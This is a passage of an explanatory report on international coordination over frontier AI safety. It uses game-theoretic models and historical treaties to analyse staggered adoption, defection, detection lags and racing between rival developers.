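# Staggered adoption and defection in international coordination on frontier AI safety

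## What would an AI safety agreement ask, and how can it be broken?

International coordination on frontier AI safety is the attempt to bring the countries and companies that build the most capable AI systems under common restraints. It relies on safety commitments, which are promises or legal duties to test, safeguard, report on, delay or limit frontier AI development. Parties rarely accept these commitments at the same time. Some join years after others and some never do, a pattern called staggered adoption. Defection is when a party accepts a commitment and then breaks it, quietly weakens it or leaves it while others keep it. Countries or companies that have accepted a common restraint form a coalition, and those that have not joined are outsiders.

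### Frontier AI and the parties that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing and programming to operating a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train the model on a very large body of examples, from which it learns a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine it for particular uses. They can then sell access to the model, publish it for anyone to download, or use it internally.

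Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Few organisations can afford this, and most of them are in the United States or China. Of the "notable" models of 2024 (a wider group than the frontier), 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba and DeepSeek. An agreement could therefore work with few signatories, but it would need both the United States and China.

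Those signatories would first have to agree on which models the agreement covers. California's law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with a very large amount of computing power, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the work of a mainly Chinese writing group, defines frontier AI by its capabilities instead and sets no fixed threshold for computing power. A computing threshold is easier to check, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it runs, which a threshold on training misses. A definition based on capabilities can still apply as the technology changes, but two governments can disagree about whether a model meets it. The World Internet Conference also leaves military AI out of its study,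 and a treaty with the same scope would exclude a good deal of AI development.

### What the parties would promise

Many existing commitments require fairly modest steps, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting when something goes wrong. Slowing down is a much larger commitment. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for pacing, which means holding development to the speed at which safety work can keep up. Leicht and Singer (2026) then listed what this would require in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Industry would need a standard for paced development, which might be a threshold for model capabilities, a rule about computing power, or a rule about how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Someone would then have to check compliance. Leicht thinks the most obvious candidates are embedded evaluators,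 who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's models, logs and internal communications. Government agencies or rival companies could also do some of the checking. Governments would have to remove legal barriers to coordination, write the standard into law and eventually extend it to other countries. Singer cautions that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows quite what is technically possible.

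The wording of a commitment matters a great deal when it involves stopping. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, illustrates this with the US government's order that month for Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. From the outside, this looked much like a voluntary pause, since the models became unavailable either way. But the order withdrew existing models, whereas a governed pause, in the commentary's sense, applies to building the next model and takes effect before its release. Even "before release" may be too late a trigger. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and a rule that begins at release does not cover them.

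### Private costs and shared benefits

Safety testing uses a developer's staff and computing power, and delaying a release can lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar problem, because a measure that slows domestic developers looks harder to justify when other countries do not seem to be adopting anything comparable. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus of October 2026 illustrates the stakes for developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to improve their own successors.

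Holding back a model can bring a developer some benefit as well as a cost. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model that outperformed competitors' models on Anthropic's own benchmarks, and let organisations that defend critical software use it first. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, but Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement also brought the company closer to some of its partners, who included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco.

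Most of the benefit of safety work, however, goes to people who did not pay for it, because many of the potential harms would fall on third parties. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, the victims and the public would bear whatever it and its insurers could not pay.

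Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety largely fits this definition, and that markets will therefore supply too little of it. Suppose a three-month delay costs a developer $2 billion and spares the world $20 billion in expected harm. If 5% of that harm would have fallen on the developer, the delay saves it only $1 billion, so it will not wait, even though the world would be $18 billion better off. It would rather have its competitors wait, so that it benefits from the added safety without sharing the cost. This is called free-riding, and countries can do it as easily as companies.

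If the share is 15% instead of 5%, the delay saves the party that pays for it $3 billion, and that party will wait whatever anyone else does. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good regardless of what others contribute, and they suggest that great powers might sometimes be in this position. However, they add that some safety techniques also make models more capable, so a government may want to keep them to itself even when sharing them would make everyone safer.

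### Three levels of commitment

AI safety commitments can be company policies, laws or agreements between governments. The standard example of a company policy is the frontier safety framework, which describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

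Company policies, laws and international agreements differ in who can undo them. A company's leaders can rewrite its policy when they choose. Courts can enforce a law until legislators change it, but only within its jurisdiction. No higher authority can compel governments to keep an agreement, so an agreement among them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

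### Five ways a commitment can fail

Suppose three countries each have one developer that normally produces a new generation of model every six months. The leader is one generation ahead of a close rival and four ahead of a distant follower. The countries negotiate a single rule requiring each developer to spend three months on safety tests after finishing a model and before starting to train the next. The rule takes effect for the leader on January 1, 2027, for the rival on July 1, 2027, and for the follower on January 1, 2029.

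Under the rule, a generation takes nine months instead of six. A developer not yet subject to the rule therefore gains 1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18 of a generation a month on one that is, or one generation every 18 months. On the agreed dates, the rival makes up a third of a generation before its own obligation begins, and the follower makes up one and a third of the four generations it is behind, but neither catches the leader.

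| Way of failing | What happens in the example | What the other parties can see |
|---|---|---|
| Joining late | The rival puts off its start from July 1, 2027 to July 1, 2028. By then it has had 18 unrestrained months and has drawn level with the leader. | The missed date |
| Staying out | The follower never accepts the rule. If the others keep to it, the follower draws level with the leader in January 2033. | The refusal, though perhaps not whether it is final |
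| Breaching in secret | The rival starts on time, but on October 1, 2027 it skips the tests and begins training its next model at an undeclared site. The others find out on March 1, 2028. | Nothing for five months |
| Weakening the terms openly | On September 1, 2028 the leader publishes a new version of its commitment, with one month of tests in place of three. | The new text |
| Withdrawing | On January 1, 2029 the leader gives notice, and on July 1, 2029 it stops testing. | Six months' warning |

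The arithmetic is crude, because real followers learn from what leaders publish and may catch up sooner, and tests sometimes improve the product. Still, it shows that the effect of a delay depends on how far behind a party is. A distant follower given two years' grace stays behind the leader, while a close rival given an extra year catches up.

A party that joins late or stays out may not have broken any promise, but it can still undermine the coalition by free-riding or by hosting work that members restrict. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk that firms relocate to avoid stricter rules. The share of restricted activity that reappears outside the coalition is called leakage.

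Secret breach, open weakening and withdrawal are all forms of defection, because the party has accepted a commitment that others are still keeping. The effect of a secret breach depends heavily on the detection lag, the time before others see the breach and can respond. In the example, the lag is five months and a new generation takes six, so the rival has almost finished its model by the time the others learn of the breach. Open weakening is harder to classify, because the leader breaks no rule when it publishes a new text and may call the change an update. Sometimes the change is an update, since a better test can take less time. It takes judgement to decide whether the new terms still require as much as the old ones, and a party that changes them quietly may avoid the question for a while.

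One failure can lead to others, because a conditional commitment binds only while competitors keep a comparable one. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. If the rival in the example had signed on such terms, the leader's new text of September 2028 could release the rival too, without any bad faith on the rival's part.

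How much harm a single failure does depends on the type of danger. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, the world faces "almost as much risk" as before. That is true of a catastrophe that one uncontrolled system could cause alone, but less clearly true of harms such as fraud, which grow with the number of poorly guarded models in use. Each developer's restraint reduces those harms somewhat, whatever the others do.

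### Planned and unplanned staggering

The follower's date of January 1, 2029 is a planned stagger because the parties agreed on it before any of them had obligations. The leader could work out what it would lose by granting two years of grace before deciding whether to sign. When the date comes, the follower's duty begins without further negotiation, and if the follower does nothing, everyone can see that it has missed a deadline.

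Suppose instead that the three had never negotiated, and that the leader's country had passed a law in 2027 while the follower's had not. Until 2029 the two situations would look the same from the outside. But this stagger is unplanned, so the follower has no deadline to miss, and the leader cannot tell whether the follower's country will eventually pass a law.

Some governments could sign an AI safety agreement and be unable to carry it out, even if they wanted to. The World Internet Conference examined how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI as of August 31, 2026. Most had institutions in place but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

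Countries that adopt rules at different times, without planning to, sometimes reach common standards anyway. Blomquist and colleagues point to nuclear safety, aviation and food safety, where domestic rules came first and international standards followed. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, led to improvements in the United States that eventually influenced standards elsewhere. Letting countries experiment in this way has some value, and common rules leave less room for it. But the pattern depends on early accidents being small enough to learn from, and on having time to learn. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI may bring risks that are rapid and borderless.

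### The choice of historical cases

No past agreement matches frontier AI closely, so it makes sense to pick cases that each share a different part of the problem. Three good ones are the Montreal Protocol, export controls on sensitive technology, and AI companies' own pledges.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, is the best-known example of planned staggered adoption. It gave developing countries later deadlines and restricted trade with countries that did not join. It can show how a coalition works when its members have different deadlines, and how it can put pressure on outsiders. But it cannot show how governments behave when the restricted activity is a source of military and economic power. Refrigerants and aerosol propellants did not give countries that kind of power, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for them.

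Export controls involve rivalry between states more directly. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, about forty countries coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. It decides by consensus, and each member applies the decisions through its own laws. The United States sharply tightened its controls on advanced chips, the hardware that frontier AI runs on, in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own rules in 2023. These cases include examples of members acting late or blocking one another. But the countries involved restrict what they sell to others without slowing their own development, and the countries they target are not prospective members, so the cases offer little evidence about how to bring a rival into an agreement.

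The companies' pledges cover the same technology and competitors that an AI safety agreement would. They are direct evidence of what happens to a promise when keeping it could make a developer fall behind its competitors. But the record is only a few years long, and much of it comes from the companies' own accounts. The failure of a voluntary pledge under competition also doesn't show whether the company would have kept the same promise if a law or treaty had required it.

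## When does it pay a country to stay outside or leave?

A government can refuse to sign a treaty, and it can usually leave one after giving notice. An international agreement therefore lasts only while its members do better inside it than outside. Most of the theory about when they do comes from environmental economics. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) used two models to study agreements that no third party can enforce. In both models, such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

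Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this theory to infectious diseases and shows that a member may stay because, if it left, the other members would reduce their own efforts, which would hurt both it and them.

### Ten countries, four members

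Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) has a version of the model simple enough to work by hand. In an example with invented numbers, there are ten identical countries, and each one that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. A country that restrains itself alone gets 1 − 3.5 = −2.5, so none does. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65.

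Each country first decides whether to sign an agreement. The signatories then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and the outsiders decide separately. Outsiders never restrain themselves, because each would lose 3.5 and gain only 1 by doing so. Signatories restrain themselves if it leaves them better off as a group. Three signatories would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 each, so they don't restrain themselves and everyone gets 0. Four would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 each, so they do.

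If one of the four leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the country that left drops from 0.5 to 0. So all four stay. A fifth member would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, but it gets 4 by staying outside, because the other four restrain themselves whether it joins or not. For the same reason, if five countries had signed, any one of them would gain by leaving. The stable outcome is four members with 0.5 each and six outsiders with 4 each, a total of 26 out of a possible 65. In general, the stable coalition's size is the smallest whole number above a ratio: what a country gives up by restraining itself, divided by the benefit that each country's restraint brings to a member. Here the ratio is 3.5 ÷ 1, so the coalition has four members.

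Every country would rather be one of the six that stay outside. Because the countries are identical, the model doesn't determine which six those will be, but it shows why a country might delay joining. A country that holds out until four others have signed gets eight times as much as each of them. But if too many hold out, no country restrains itself and they all get nothing.

In Barrett's model, agreements attract the most members when countries have the least to gain from cooperating. When restraint has a cost of 9.5, all ten countries form a stable coalition, but they gain only 0.5 each, or 5 in total. At a cost of 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but the stable coalition has just two members and the ten countries gain only 17 in total. This happens because, when the cost is low relative to the benefits, a small group will continue to restrain itself without the others, and the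 others stay out because they know this.

### Punishment, cheating and leaving

The threat of retaliation may not hold a larger group together, even though countries deal with one another year after year. Suppose all ten restrain themselves and agree that if anyone defects, everyone will abandon restraint for good. Nobody would defect if they believed the threat. But after a defection, the other nine would each give up 6.5 a year to keep their word, so they would do better to forgive and start again.

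Barrett therefore counts a punishment as credible only if the punishers wouldn't rather renegotiate, and shows that no rule does better than a fairly mild one. Under this rule, the defector goes back to restraint while the others take a break from it, and each of the others gets 1 during the break. Forgiving the defector instead would give each of them 6.5 with ten countries and 1.5 with five, so in both cases they forgive. With four countries it would give them only 0.5, so they prefer to punish, and the limit is again four.

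In theory, cheating is less of a problem than leaving, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as an outsider would. A threat strong enough to stop members from leaving would therefore also stop them from cheating. This assumes that countries can see what the others are doing, which may not be true of AI development. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that full membership doesn't prove that an agreement has overcome free-riding, since countries may have promised so little that all of them are willing to sign and comply.

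### Three ways to change the game

Barrett (2005), in *Environment and Statecraft*, drew on more than three hundred treaties and argued that a treaty has to make it in countries' interests to behave as it prescribes, rather than only tell them how to behave.

The simplest device is a participation threshold, the number of members that must join before obligations take effect. A threshold of four protects the countries that sign first, because they lose nothing until a fourth country signs. Without it, a country that signed early and began restraining itself at once would lose 2.5 for as long as it was alone. However, the threshold does not make the coalition any larger.

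A threshold of ten gives each country a reason to sign only if it expects the treaty to lapse without it. Refusing would then leave every country with 0, while signing brings it 6.5. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine can rewrite the treaty and get 5.5 each, and the tenth then gets 9. A country that expects them to do this will refuse. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than their thresholds require, and infers that thresholds mostly help countries coordinate and do less to deter free-riding.

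Members can also pay outsiders to join. A fifth country loses 2.5 by joining the four, but its restraint is worth 4 to them together, so both sides can gain from a deal. If each of the four pays it 0.7, it ends up with 4.3 instead of 4, and they end up with 0.8 each instead of 0.5. But any of the four can then do better by leaving. The four countries that remain are enough to make continued restraint worthwhile for them, and the one that left gets 4 instead of 0.8. Barrett concludes that payments alone have virtually no effect on what an agreement can sustain. They matter more when countries differ. In the ozone treaty, for instance, payments made joining attractive to poor countries and made it fairer to threaten them with penalties.

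William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, also worries that payments between countries won't lead to a stable division of the gains. Suppose that three regions share a surplus of 300, and any two of them can decide how to divide it. If they begin with 100 each, two of them can switch to a split of 110, 110 and 80, and some pair can always improve on whatever split comes next. Nordhaus leaves payments out of his own scheme, though he accepts that very poor countries can't take on the same duties as rich ones. *Side payments*, which simulates climate clubs with payments between countries, describes the payments as an effective but expensive way to build a club, with total flows of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

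The most powerful device is a penalty on trade with outsiders. Suppose that an outsider loses 0.6 for each member that restricts trade with it, and that the restrictions cost the members nothing. The choice facing a country then depends on how many others have joined:

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out, no penalty | Payoff from staying out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
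| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 3.6 |

With the penalty, a country does better to join once five others have, and a coalition of all ten is stable. Joining is now a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the others choose. But the coalition of four is still stable, since a fifth country gets 1.6 outside and 1.5 inside. If only four join, the penalty makes things worse, because each of the six outsiders loses 2.4 and the total falls from 26 to 11.6. A participation threshold would help, because if the treaty takes effect only once it has six members, every remaining outsider then wants to join.

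Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry out their threats. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's threat was credible mainly because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. Members worried about leakage, which gave them their own reason to restrict trade with those countries. Leakage makes it harder for a few countries to act alone, but it can also make a coalition's threats more believable.

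### Nordhaus's simulated clubs

Nordhaus tested trade penalties on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using 2011 data on their output, emissions and trade. Members of a "climate club" keep their domestic price on carbon dioxide at or above a common target, and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Nordhaus ran 44 versions, combining four target prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with tariffs from 0% to 10%. In each, the computer started from some coalition, picked a group of regions at random, and switched the members among them to outsiders and the outsiders to members. It kept the change if every region in the group gained, and repeated the process until it could find no group whose regions would all gain by switching.

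Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price. At target prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, joining was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and even a 10% tariff didn't bring everyone in. Six of the 44 versions of the model never reached a stable membership. Across the versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa, whose economy is very carbon-intensive, in 45%.

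Suppose the target is $25 and all the other high-income countries have joined. Joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but would gain it $44.1 billion with a 4% tariff. Much of that gain is the $36.7 billion it would collect by taxing imports from countries still outside, and this income disappears as they join. If every country had joined and the tariff were 2%, the United States would still lose $10 billion a year by leaving.

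The most serious objection is that outsiders may retaliate. In the simulations, they never answer the club's tariffs with their own, because Nordhaus assumes that countries have already changed trade law to forbid it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. Countries hold back from raising tariffs because they expect others to respond, so an outsider already facing tariffs has little reason to hold back. In their model, if the parties could rule out retaliation, every country might join whatever the others did. If outsiders can retaliate, the tariffs at best create a coordination game, in which countries can get stuck outside the club. At worst, staying out remains every country's best choice despite the tariffs.

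Barrett and Dannenberg also tested this in the laboratory, with players voting on whether to tie trade to contributions to a public good. In some groups a single vote could impose the link on everybody, while others needed a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for the rest. The single-vote groups attempted the link more often but coordinated less well, and the groups that needed a majority did better overall. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy. Nordhaus concedes part of this, since a tariff on all of an outsider's goods, whatever their carbon content, is a major departure from existing trade law.

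Still, the result at a tariff of zero doesn't depend on any assumption about retaliation, and it agrees with Barrett's theory. Neither gives much reason to expect a large voluntary coalition when the gains from cooperation are large and outsiders face no penalty.

### When the danger has a threshold

In the ten-country example, each act of restraint does the same amount of good. Some dangers, however, cause no great harm until they reach a threshold, and then they cause a disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether people cooperate better when they face a danger of this kind.

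In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Before buying any chips, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding.

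When the groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips, eight out of ten avoided the loss. When they knew how many chips they needed but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten avoided it. But all 20 groups failed when the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. They bought about 80 chips on average, although their members had proposed about 167.

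The incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose 15 chips complete the total spends €6 and saves €15. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 that every chip pays, for a total of €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1, so the students face the same problem as the ten countries, because buying the chip loses the student money even though it is worth €2 to the group.

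This suggests that cooperation should fail once the range of possible thresholds passes a certain width, which for these payoffs is 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, with 100 students in each:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
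|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Success nearly vanished when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, as the theory predicts. The last column also matters because the students made the same kind of non-binding pledge throughout, and kept it when doing so was in their interest.

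*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did especially badly when they didn't even know the odds of each possible threshold. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people still contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none. All these results come from students risking small sums in a laboratory. Governments have more to lose and more time to negotiate, but the students' task was easier in some ways, because they were in identical positions and could see exactly what everyone had contributed.

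### Which game is frontier AI safety?

Frontier AI safety might be a public good like the one in the ten-country example, as Blomquist and colleagues argue. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) extends the argument to preparing for accidents, where the benefits are widely spread but the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps emergency capacity in reserve. By Blomquist and colleagues' definitions, however, a safety technique that a government keeps to itself would be a club good rather than a public good, because the government can withhold it from others, even though their using it would not use it up.

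If AI safety is a public good, the small number of leading countries is a reason for hope. In the two-country case of Barrett's model, if both countries would gain from restraining themselves together, neither gains by leaving, because the other would then stop restraining itself. The United States and China come close to this case for now. The theory applies less easily to companies, as Barrett warns, because companies that may legally cooperate can sign a contract and enforce it in court, while those that may not can't negotiate openly.

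AI could also be so dangerous that each country would want to avoid the danger even if it had to act alone. Barrett argues that ozone depletion was like this for industrial countries, because each stood to gain enough from a ban to want one whatever the others did. A government that expected its own developers to lose control of their next model would have a similar reason to stop them, since a lead over its rivals would not make up for the harm. To decide to act, it would need good evidence of the risk more than a treaty.

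A country that stops its own developers is protected only if nobody else builds the same thing. Leicht warns that a single defector leaves almost as much risk as before, which would mean that restraint works only if every country takes part. Suppose that the ten countries each get a benefit of 10 if all of them restrain themselves and nothing otherwise. With everyone in, each gets a net 6.5, and a country that leaves gets 0, so the full coalition holds without any penalty for leaving. But a government that doubts the danger may leave anyway, and the other nine then lose the whole benefit.

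Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Mengesha applies the threshold experiments to AI for this reason, and says that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's results support only the claim about location, since uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Their theory also gives more reason for hope about very large disasters than the laboratory results do, because it predicts that cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the loss is larger. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the critical width would have been about 158 chips, and a threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 would no longer have given them a reason to free-ride. On this reasoning, a government that believes AI could kill most of its citizens should be willing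 to stop well short of the earliest possible danger point. But the students all agreed that the loss would be at least €10, while some governments may put the expected loss from AI close to zero.

Finally, AI development might be a race for advantage. In the ten-country example, when an outsider carries on, a member loses only the benefit of that outsider's restraint. Military and commercial rivals lose more, because the outsider gets ahead of them. Suppose each outsider's progress lowers each member's net benefit by 0.2. With six outsiders, each member of the coalition of four now gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, so the coalition breaks up. It now takes five members to make restraint worthwhile. Blomquist and colleagues allow for something like this when they warn that great powers pursuing safety separately may still provoke one another into racing.

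The behavior of companies and governments fits this picture better than the other two. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, describes a company worried about losing to its rivals, and governments often talk about AI in similar terms. That may only show what they currently believe about the danger. Two governments can also hold different beliefs. When one would stop if the other did, but the other would rather win, an agreement between them has to give both a reason to stay.

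## When will rival AI developers slow down together?

The basic ten-country example leaves out racing, in which each developer's progress hurts the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. Teams also feel enmity towards one another, on a scale from 0, where they don't mind who builds a safe AI first, to 1, where they find losing as bad as a disaster.

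If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each team's safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With μ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams. With enmity still at 1, telling both teams how capable each one is raises their risk from 50% to 67%, because teams that find themselves nearly level reduce safety to win.

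These teams choose once and can't respond to each other. This leaves out most of what an agreement does, because developers who promise to slow down if others do have to watch each other and react. More recent models let developers do both.

### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each developer picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and each can see how capable the other has become. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. If that developer goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently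 end both developers' profits. Pacing here means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

Four quantities determine what the developers do:

- α is the rate at which a developer's profit grows with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. It is smaller than α.
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a developer values later profits.
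- The effective hazard summarises the danger of racing. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it actually is.

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both developers switch from pacing to racing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, both do better by racing, and neither will keep a promise to pace. If only one developer speeds up, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, because it also pulls away from its rival. If the hazard is above that amount, the extra profit isn't worth the danger, even to a developer acting alone.

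Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, where the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an equilibrium, neither developer gains by changing its behavior alone. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

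At a hazard of 0.9, for instance, two developers that are level with each other each earn 0.4 by pacing and 0.3448 by racing, measured against their current rate of profit, so both prefer to pace. But suppose one of them is at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 if it slows to the safe speed until the rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It keeps racing because slowing down would give up its lead for only a short safe period.

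If the rival would start pacing once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370 to the leader. That is much more than the leader would lose to an uncooperative rival, so a leader unsure which kind it faces should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will join in.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down first, the follower races until it catches up, and then both pace together. This staggered adoption requires the leader to give up its lead. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader will do so if it is less than about 0.29 units of capability ahead. With a hazard of 0.6, it will do so only if it is less than 0.04 units ahead, so an agreement would require developers with nearly equal capabilities. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead may refuse these terms even if the companies would accept them.

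### The longest delay that pacing can survive

So far, each developer has seen the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each new model stays hidden for a fixed time L before release. Both developers promise to pace, and each will race permanently once it sees that the other has sped up. A developer that cheats therefore gets a head start of length L. Its payoff from cheating is B(L), and pacing lasts only if B(L) is no greater than the value of pacing, which is 0.4 here.

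With their example's numbers and a constant hazard λ, the formula becomes:

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

The first term is what a developer that cheats would gain if its rival never found out. The rest is its loss from the rival's response, which shrinks as the lag grows. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.417 if the rival never detects it and 0.345 if the rival detects it at once. The longest tolerable lag, at which B(L) reaches 0.4, is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the two values are 0.476 and 0.385, and the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09.

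These lags and the largest leads in the table are this report's own calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and do not appear in their paper.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing (pacing is worth 0.4) | Largest lead a leader will give up | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
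| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | Any | Any |

One unit of time is how long a racing developer takes to add one unit of capability, which in this example multiplies its profit by about seven if its rival stands still. If that took a year, the tolerable lags would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that developers value profits a year away at 5% of today's, and real companies are far more patient than that. With a discount rate of 2, the lags become 0.98 and 0.14 units of time. The figures in months therefore mean little, but at both discount rates, a developer that sees a hazard of 0.9 tolerates a lag about seven times as long as one that sees a hazard of 0.6.

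Even these lags may be overestimates, because they assume that the injured developer would race permanently. Barrett's objection to unforgiving punishments applies here too, since both developers would gain by going back to pacing, and a developer that expects to be forgiven has more reason to cheat. The extension also assumes that a hidden model creates no danger until its release, although an internal model could cause harm before then.

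*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader. But both countries keep accumulating computing power during the pause, so the follower can catch up faster if it waits to cheat. After 24 months, it needs only 5.7 months. In Gan's example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause may therefore be too slow later. The inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact values.

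### More than two developers

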